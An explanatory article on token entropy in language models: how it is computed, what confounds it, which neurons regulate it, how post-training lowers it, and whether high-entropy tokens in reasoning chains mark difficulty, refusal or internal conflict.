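# Does token entropy reveal difficulty, refusal or internal conflict in language models?

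## Token entropy and how it is measured

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. It is zero when one token is certain and larger when many remain possible. Researchers and developers often read high entropy as a sign that a question is hard for the model, that the model is close to refusing a request, or that it has an internal conflict between two incompatible responses. Experiments are needed to test these readings, and the results depend a good deal on exactly what researchers measure.

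Entropy varies a lot within a single response. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plots it token by token for an AI agent working through a task from SWE-Smith, a collection of software-repair problems. Entropy jumps at the start of each new action and then declines as the agent writes the action out, probably because several commands could sensibly come next, but the first few tokens of a command mostly determine the rest. The pattern is weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the agent researches on the web. Those runs contain long stretches of search results and web pages, which are hard to predict, so some of the high entropy there seems to come from text the model read rather than wrote.

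People tend to describe such curves in mental terms. *ERR+* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to reason more efficiently, compares two attempts by the same model at one problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The running mean of entropy falls after an early exploratory stretch in the correct attempt and stays high in the wrong one. The paper calls the first pattern "decisive commitment to a solution path" and the second "unresolved uncertainty". Two attempts at one problem establish very little, but the paper goes on to larger samples.

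Token entropy is appealing partly because the alternatives are poor. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers, and found that reported confidence was highest for plausible fabrications. Training can shape anything a model writes about itself. They argue that entropy, which is not visible in the finished text, is a by-product of the computation and much harder for training to adjust separately.

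### From text to a sampled token

Software first cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers revise these vectors in sequence, passing information from earlier positions to later ones. From the final vector at the last position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_V$ into probabilities:

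$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $T$ is the temperature, which divides the logits and which the user can often set. A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token each time. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

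Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this maximum is $\ln V$ nats, or about 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000.

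Take a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |

The model computed the same logits in all three rows, but the entropy more than doubles from the first to the last, so a reported entropy means little without its temperature. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) and *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) both include temperature in their definitions of entropy. Wang's group studied reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models and generated the text it analysed at temperature 1.

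*Explore Briefly, Then Decide* interprets token entropy as uncertainty about the next token, which is true by definition. Treating it as uncertainty about the answer to a question, or about whether to answer at all, requires a further inference. Wang and colleagues note that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the token sampled from it. The same word, such as "because", can therefore appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in another.

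### The different entropies

Surprisal is $-\ln p$ for the token that the sampler drew. Commercial interfaces usually report its negative, the log probability or "logprob". Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible tokens, and at a single position the two can differ widely. In the example above at temperature 1, entropy is 0.83 nats, but surprisal is 0.41 if the first token is drawn and 2.41 if the third is. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, so it also depends on the tokens drawn. OpenAI suggests it in a developer guide as a gauge of a model's overall confidence in a result.

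First-token entropy is token entropy at the first position of the response. It interests researchers who study refusal because the opening words often determine whether the response is a refusal. Mean response entropy is the average over all positions, and maximum response entropy is the highest value at any position. Averaging hides isolated peaks. For example, a response of 200 tokens with one position at 2 nats and the other 199 at 0.02 has a mean of about 0.03. The maximum captures the peak, but a choice among synonyms can produce a peak as easily as a more important choice can. Some papers average over smaller units. *InfoDensity* (2026) takes the mean over each step of a chain of reasoning and treats a drop in uncertainty as a sign that the step was useful.

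None of these captures the uncertainty over everything the model might have written. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree, in which a single response follows one path and leaves out what would have come after a different draw. In an example adapted from the paper, the first token is "foo" or "bar" with equal probability, "foo" ends the response, and "bar" leads to a thousand equally likely continuations. The token entropies add up to 0.69 nats along the "foo" path and 7.6 nats along any "bar" path. The entropy over all outputs is the average of the two, about 4.1 nats, which can't be calculated from a single response.

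Several measures therefore use many responses to the same prompt. Choice entropy is the entropy of the final choices, such as the letters chosen in a multiple-choice test. Seven As and three Bs in ten samples give 0.61 nats. Semantic entropy extends this to free text by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes one procedure, in which a second model turns each sampled answer into a vector and a clustering program groups the vectors. In the paper's example, four of five answers confirm that a bank's quarterly profit rose and one contradicts it, which gives 0.50 nats regardless of how the four are worded.

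Decision entropy is uncertainty about which course the response takes, such as refusing or complying, regardless of wording. It can be higher or lower than first-token entropy. If a model always refuses a certain request but opens with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" equally often, its first-token entropy is 1.10 nats and its decision entropy is zero. If it instead refuses half the time and complies half the time, always opening with "I", its first-token entropy is zero and its decision entropy is 0.69 nats. A forking token is one at which a different choice would change the later course or result of the response. Wang and colleagues, among others, use the term for high-entropy tokens generally, which assumes that a different choice at those tokens would have that effect.

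The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Surprisal and the token-level entropies come from the single pass that produces the response, because the model computes the distribution anyway. The sampled measures need several full responses for every prompt, and semantic entropy usually needs another model as well. If the choice fits in one token, such as A or B given with no reasoning beforehand, one pass gives its whole distribution and no sampling is needed. The entropy measured across $N$ sampled responses cannot exceed $\ln N$ nats, which is 1.61 for five responses. Pesaranghader and Li warn that sampling settings that produce too much diversity artificially inflate semantic entropy, while settings that produce too little can miss real inconsistencies.

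Token entropy and choice entropy can differ even on a question with a one-word answer. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without. It answered 4 every time, so the observed choice entropy was zero. But the interface reported a mean probability for that answer of 0.3 under one wording and 0.59 under the other, with token entropy of about 1.2 bits (0.8 nats) in both. At those probabilities, the chance of ten 4s in a row is less than 1 in 5,000, so the interface may not have sampled from the distribution it reported.

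### Who can measure them

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it and record the full probability distribution at every token position. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested only open models, but its serving software returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so it rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. Toney-Wails and Wails met the same limit of 20 in the commercial interfaces to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and assigned the remaining probability to an extra token labelled "other".

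Both methods can only underestimate the true entropy, though by different amounts. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for users of Google's models, a model classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The listed log probabilities convert to 0.979 for "Neutral", 0.008 for "Positive" and 0.004 for "Negative", leaving about 0.01 unlisted. Rescaling gives an entropy of 0.07 nats, and the "other" method gives 0.12. The underestimate matters most at positions where the distribution is flat, because more of the probability lies outside the list, and these are often the positions of interest.

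That guide introduced log probabilities for Gemini in July 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token, and described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". In August 2026, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

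OpenAI has also restricted access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature, and the November entry for GPT-6.2 does not announce the return of either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities among the fields that Claude's OpenAI-style interface ignores.

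Outsiders can still send such a model the same prompt many times and compute choice, semantic or decision entropy from the answers, though for GPT-6 Astra only at whatever temperature OpenAI has set. They can also estimate a next-token distribution by repeated sampling, at some expense. Pesaranghader and Li also mention running the finished text through an open model and computing entropy from that model's predictions. They note that this measures the open model's uncertainty and can mislead if the two models differ in knowledge or style. These limits probably explain much of why most experiments on token entropy use open models, typically with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It is hard for anyone outside the companies to check whether the results carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

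### Training and what lies behind the output

Training changes entropy, so it matters which kind of model an experiment used. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a request where a base model might continue it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the final answer.

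Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as they process text, including the vectors described above. Entropy reduces the final result of these computations to one number, so very different activations can produce the same entropy. Researchers commonly study activations in two ways, probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test that by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

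*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* indicates how much information activations can hold beyond the visible words. The researchers took chains of thought from six open models, of roughly 4 to 120 billion parameters, on problems from AIME 2025. They deleted all but the lowest-entropy tokens and made each model answer from what remained. When the model recomputed its activations from the shortened text, it needed 50 to 70 percent of the chain to keep more than 90 percent of its original accuracy. When the researchers instead copied in the remaining tokens' activations from the full chain, 20 to 30 percent was enough.

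## Why the same entropy can have different causes

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities. If two tokens exchange probabilities, the entropy stays the same, so it doesn't show what the alternatives are or why the model splits probability between them. For each of the four prompts in the table below, a hypothetical model gives two next tokens a probability of one half each, so the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats.

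| Prompt | Next tokens | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| She lay down on the | sofa, couch | Two words for one thing |
| I tossed a fair coin and it came up | heads, tails | Chance |
| The church in (a small village) is dedicated to Saint | Peter, Paul | The model does not know |
| Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of | Italy, France | The prompt contradicts the model's memory |

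The Paris prompt comes from *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), which built a set of such prompts to contradict what each model had learned.

The word "uncertainty" fits all four cases only loosely. With the sofa prompt, the model may be uncertain only about wording. The coin prompt involves aleatoric uncertainty, meaning chance in the world. More knowledge would not improve on an even split, so the output should have high entropy. The church prompt involves epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. It has a right answer, which a better-informed model would give. With the Paris prompt, the model has the relevant knowledge, but the prompt supports a different answer.

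Entropy alone can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can tell them apart by regrouping the tokens or changing the prompt and then checking the distribution. Grouping the tokens by meaning reduces the entropy of the sofa prompt to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. Adding a page about the village to the prompt should settle the church question. Deleting the false sentence about Italy should leave "France" with nearly all the probability. For the coin, no information available before the toss would help predict the result.

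Real distributions usually mix several causes. If every token belongs to exactly one meaning, the entropy divides into two parts:

$$H(\text{token}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{token} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the wording given the meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example that uses whole phrases instead of tokens. For one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded with the same information, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.60 both times. If the remaining 0.40 is split in both cases into 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 among other responses, the entropy over phrases is 1.37 nats for the first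 prompt and 1.42 for the second, while the entropy over meanings is 1.03 for both.

Grouping answers by meaning doesn't make the model's probabilities accurate. In the die-rolling experiment described earlier, DeepSeek's interface gave one face far more than its fair share of the probability. Dixon therefore adds a step that fits the grouped probabilities to known answers and tests the fit on new cases. Paraphrasing the prompt left the resulting estimates largely unchanged, but reordering the evidence affected them.

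### Confounds that move entropy

All four causes concern what the model might say next. Entropy also changes for reasons that have little to do with this, and researchers have to control for them before attributing a difference in entropy to difficulty, refusal or conflict.

Temperature acts on entropy directly. *On-Policy Residual Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the rate of change, writing $\beta$ for $1/T$:

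$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so lowering the temperature reduces entropy unless all the logits are equal, in which case entropy stays the same. The most likely token remains the most likely, even if it is wrong.

Temperature also affects entropy indirectly, because it influences which tokens the sampler draws, and the model then continues from those tokens. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text. Its entropy stayed roughly flat along the passage at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. Recomputing every entropy at temperature 1 therefore removes only the direct effect. It is safer to use the same temperature for all sampling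 and entropy calculations.

A response's mean token entropy can depend on its length. Suppose two responses both have 1 nat of entropy at each of their first ten positions and 0.1 nats at every later position. The mean is 0.55 nats if the response stops at 20 tokens and 0.15 if it runs to 200, even though the two have the same entropy at each of the first 20 positions. Maximum entropy tends to rise with length instead, because a longer response has more chances to reach a high peak. Refusals are often much shorter than the answers researchers compare them with, so length can substantially affect these comparisons. Comparing the same number of positions in each response removes this effect.

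Entropy also changes over the course of a response, rising in some models and falling in others. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the early and late parts of responses to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mean entropy fell from 0.865 to 0.477 in a small LLaMA model and from 0.528 to 0.002 in a DeepSeek model, but rose from 0.508 to 0.996 in a Gemma model and from 0.245 to 0.500 in a Qwen model. No single correction would work for all four, so researchers have to compare similar positions within one model, or estimate that model's usual entropy at each position and subtract it.

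Tokenization determines where the entropy from a choice appears. If a model is evenly split between two names and each is a single token, the entropy is 0.69 nats at one position. If each name takes three tokens and the first settles which name it is, the same choice gives entropies of 0.69, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.23. "San Diego" and "San Jose" begin with the same word, so a split between them adds nothing to first-token entropy and appears one position later. Computing the probability of each complete answer avoids this problem. Tokenization can also make token averages misleading when comparing languages or models with different vocabularies.

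Genre and stock phrases strongly affect token entropy. After "Once upon a", the next token is almost certain whatever the story is about, and models open many refusals with equally fixed phrases. To control for this, researchers can measure entropy on the same phrase in a setting where the state being studied is absent, or leave formulaic tokens out of the average.

Entropy also depends on the source of the text. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat responses and 1.74 nats when it processed web text, but the two kinds of text differed in genre, chat formatting and author. They then had several models process responses to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by other models. In models of about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on text by other models, so genre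 and formatting probably account for most of the original gap.

Calculating entropy from only the most probable tokens lowers it and can also reverse the ranking of distributions by entropy. A distribution spread evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9 nats. If only the top 20 tokens are visible, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 3.0 nats, the highest value possible for 20 tokens. Assigning the missing 98 percent to a single "other" token instead gives 0.16 nats, so the flattest distribution in an experiment could appear to be one of the most certain. Only the full distribution removes this problem. When it is unavailable, researchers can report how much probability the visible tokens cover and repeat the analysis with different cut-offs. *Think Just Enough* (2025), which uses entropy to measure confidence in reasoning, includes a check of this kind.

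### How the network sets the spread

Some of the variation in entropy comes from parts of the network that adjust confidence but have little effect on which token is most likely. The main study, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), examined neurons in the last layer of several open models, with the most detail on GPT-2 Small. A neuron is a single unit of a layer. When active, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers, its output weights, to the vector the model is building up.

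Earlier researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2 with unusually large output weights that barely changed any logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably doing something useful. Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the step just before the logits. There a layer called LayerNorm takes the final vector $x$, subtracts its mean $m$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. A matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, then converts the result into logits. Leaving out some learned constants,

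$$z = W_U \, \frac{x - m}{\sigma}$$

In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by $W_U$. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output is therefore nearly invisible in the logits, but it makes the vector larger and so increases the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to some $\sigma'$. LayerNorm then divides everything else in the vector by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together:

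$$z' \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} \, z$$

This has the same effect as a temperature of $\sigma'/\sigma$, so entropy rises. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. In a real model the order can change slightly, because the directions have a small effect on the logits.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by replacing a neuron's activation with its average value and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once with LayerNorm adjusting as usual and once with its divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

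One of the six neurons seems to work as a hedge. It makes GPT-2 Small slightly worse when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the writer had misspelled "mesotherapy", and the neuron became active where the model was predicting the correct spelling. The team also tested repeated text by doubling passages of 100 tokens, so that the second half was an exact copy of the first. Entropy dropped sharply in the second half. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average level there, entropy fell by up to a further 70 percent. The neuron had been holding entropy up on text that was easy to predict, so entropy can overstate how difficult a text is for the model.

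The same study describes token frequency neurons, mainly in Pythia 410M. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They can move the output towards the token frequencies of the training text, which is roughly what the model predicts when the context gives little information. Unlike the entropy neurons, they can change the ranking of tokens, because they move common and rare tokens in opposite directions. One of them increases entropy by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

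Later work largely supports the LayerNorm explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to divide by a fixed number instead of $\sigma$. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons had no effect. The retrained model was also more confident. Its mean entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. The team suspects that other changes contributed, because the overconfidence was greater than the loss of these neurons would suggest.

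*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds a related mechanism in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate directions, and removed directions that $W_U$ maps almost to zero. Removing some of these changed entropy far more than removing random ones did, apparently through RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm. Removing others had almost no effect.

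Large weights are less essential than they first appeared. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found neurons that write to the same kind of directions but have smaller weights than their neighbours. They also disabled such neurons while models answered prompts like the one about Paris, and more answers switched to the claim in the prompt than when they disabled random neurons. The effect was small. In Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.4 percent of answers that had come from memory switched, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither source, 2.5 percent switched, compared with 0.3 percent for random neurons. So these neurons occasionally change the answer when the decision is close, but they do not seem to resolve most conflicts between memory and the prompt.

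As *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out, this line of work explains how a model adjusts the confidence of its output and leaves open how it assesses its confidence while producing an answer. G. and Lindsey identified one signal that feeds into the adjustment. They appended different tokens to the same context and compared the entropy before, $H$, with the entropy after. The change $\Delta H$ depended on the surprisal $S$ of the appended token:

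$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \, \frac{S - H}{H} + b$$

Entropy $H$ is the expected surprisal, so $S - H$ measures how much a token's surprisal $S$ exceeded what the model expected. An unexpected word makes the model less certain about the next one. Researchers found directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track surprisal. Steering the model towards high surprisal raised its output entropy, and steering it towards low surprisal reduced it. They could also easily read the model's entropy from a separate direction in its activations, but steering along that direction barely changed the output.

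The slope $a$ was similar for the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model. The constant $b$ was near zero for both on web text, but strongly negative when the instruction-tuned model answered in chat format. In that setting, entropy tended to fall from one token to the next even when nothing unusual had happened, which is one sign of training's effect on the model.

### What post-training does to entropy

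Post-training is the training done after the base model is complete, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It usually reduces entropy, often without a matching rise in accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent probability are correct 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, before post-training and much less so afterwards.

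In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this to free-text answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained versions were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

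Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. A base model's training penalises it for every token to which it gave low probability. If it is 70 percent confident on some class of questions but right on only 60 percent, it can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This works only if the model has some information about its likely answers before it starts writing. Consistent with this, base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned at length before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards the highest-scoring response and provides no comparable incentive to keep probabilities accurate.

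A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B fits this account. The base model and a version with supervised instruction tuning, which uses the same kind of penalty as base training, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the response people preferred from each pair. *ENVS* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, similarly argues that supervised training pulls a model's entropy towards that of its training data, which can be higher or lower than the model's starting entropy. Compared with the starting model, the choice entropy of the agents' actions on 54 test situations was higher after supervised training and lower after reinforcement learning.

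How reinforcement learning reduces entropy is fairly well understood. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate the change to a covariance. For a small update that alters each token's logit by $\Delta z$,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p, \Delta z)$$

Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. Adding 0.5 to the logit of the likelier token reduces entropy to 0.39, while adding it to the other raises entropy to 0.60. A model that is reasonably good at a task gives most of its probability to tokens that lead to reward, so rewarding successful responses mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely. The model then explores less, which strengthens the pattern. *What Broke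 & Why* (2026) documents a recent run in which a search agent's mean entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Entropy and performance were so closely related that the formula $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ predicts performance $R$ from mean entropy $H$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and dataset. Cui and colleagues concluded that models gain performance by losing entropy, and that performance stops improving once entropy runs out. The formula applies to training in which nothing is done to keep entropy up.

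Training does not have to trade entropy for performance. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its original level. Performance on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than without the bonus. They also found that training settings could determine whether entropy fell or rose. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and loosening the upper limit from 20 to 28 percent made entropy increase during training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which entropy goes too high, which it calls "entropy explosion". Two initially identical models could therefore differ widely in entropy on the same question because of a training setting unrelated to the question.

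In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), first-token entropy fell steadily while Pythia 2.8B went through reinforcement learning on a broad measure of response quality. This could mislead studies that treat first-token entropy as a sign of hesitation, because its normal level depends on how far training has gone.

Raising the temperature after post-training only partly undoes its effect, so post-training must do more than lower the model's internal temperature. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 after DPO. Choosing the best single temperature reduced the error to 0.113, while further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest why. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its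 incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so low entropy became more common but less informative about which responses were right.

The reduction also varies by context. G. and Lindsey found that five instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's. Entropy fell further when a model processed its own text, though this effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters. In OLMo-3 32B, the base model showed essentially no effect from processing its own text. Supervised tuning produced the effect only in the Assistant's turn, DPO extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning widened the gap.

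Post-trained models also write about a narrower range of topics. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for seven other subjects, such as sports and inventions. For every subject, the instruction-tuned version chose its favourite topic more often than the base version did and named fewer topics overall. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a response on some other topic, such as "Haggis is", the instruction-tuned model's entropy stayed higher for the next few hundred tokens than when the prompt had asked about that topic, even though the topic was no harder and the model had no reason to refuse. Experiments that supply part of a response, or measure entropy on text written by people or another model, can produce the same rise.

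## High-entropy tokens in a chain of reasoning

The entropy in a chain of reasoning is concentrated in a minority of positions. At the rest, the model gives almost all the probability to one token. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote at temperature 1 while working on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. About half (50.64 percent) had entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20 percent had entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

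*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. These are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy. A response's mean entropy therefore depends mainly on how many high-entropy tokens it contains and how high their entropy is. This finding does not show whether the mean tracks the difficulty of the whole problem.

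Wang and colleagues also calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had some of the lowest. They regarded the high-entropy tokens as forks in the reasoning and argued that models benefit from keeping the entropy of these tokens high.

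Guan's group found similar words but judged them less favorably. In one of its examples, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small mistake while checking the answer, and then gets stuck repeatedly writing "Wait". The group's method divides the mean entropy of a recent stretch of text by the mean over the chain so far, and ends the reasoning when the ratio gets too high. This improved accuracy more than other early-stopping methods did. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), which examined the 5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain, likewise interprets the frequent "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" as signs of hesitation.

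These word lists probably make connectives look more dominant than they are. Ranking words by average entropy ignores how often each one occurs, so a fairly rare word can outrank a symbol that accounts for many more high-entropy positions. Guan's group also kept only complete English words in its list, which excluded digits and operators. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) estimated that a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens made up 26 to 41 percent of the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy in models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, and 3 percent or less in GPT-2 and Pythia. All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that starts new attempts from chosen points in an existing solution. On AIME problems, the most common branching tokens were variables, digits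 and operators.

### Do high-entropy tokens matter more?

In the first of two experiments, Wang and colleagues set one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, then varied one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature reduced AIME scores much more for the high-entropy tokens than for the others. Raising it moderately for the high-entropy tokens improved scores, but raising it for the others could produce nonsense.

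Some of this follows from how temperature works. Halving the temperature turns a 0.99 to 0.01 split between two tokens into 0.9999 to 0.0001, which barely affects what the sampler draws, but it turns a 0.6 to 0.4 split into 0.69 to 0.31. Lowering the temperature at low-entropy positions therefore couldn't have done much, however important those tokens were. Raising it there makes the sampler draw more wrong digits and misspelled words. The experiment is good evidence that variety at high-entropy positions helps on average, but it doesn't show how many of those positions affect the answer.

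In the second experiment, the team trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update them. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of models trained on all tokens.

| Base model | AIME 2024: all tokens | AIME 2024: top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens | AIME 2025: top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
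| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training the 8B model on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy worked much worse than training it on all tokens. The team concluded that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the improvement from this kind of training.

I would expect low-entropy tokens to contribute little even if they were important to the reasoning.

 

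When training reinforces a token with probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Near-certain tokens therefore contribute little to training, whatever their role in the argument. The models trained on the top 20 percent of tokens by entropy also wrote longer responses. On AIME 2025, the 14B model's average rose from about 7,100 tokens to 12,100, which may account for some of its gain. The method also beat ordinary training on Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues found the result less convincing.

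Later studies suggest that entropy alone is a rough guide to which tokens are useful in training. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, point out that the sampler can draw either a likely or a very unlikely token at a high-entropy position. They compared each token's surprisal $S$ with the entropy $H$ at its position, using the index $1 - S/H$, and trained only on tokens with intermediate values. On Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than training on all tokens and beat the top-20-percent rule.

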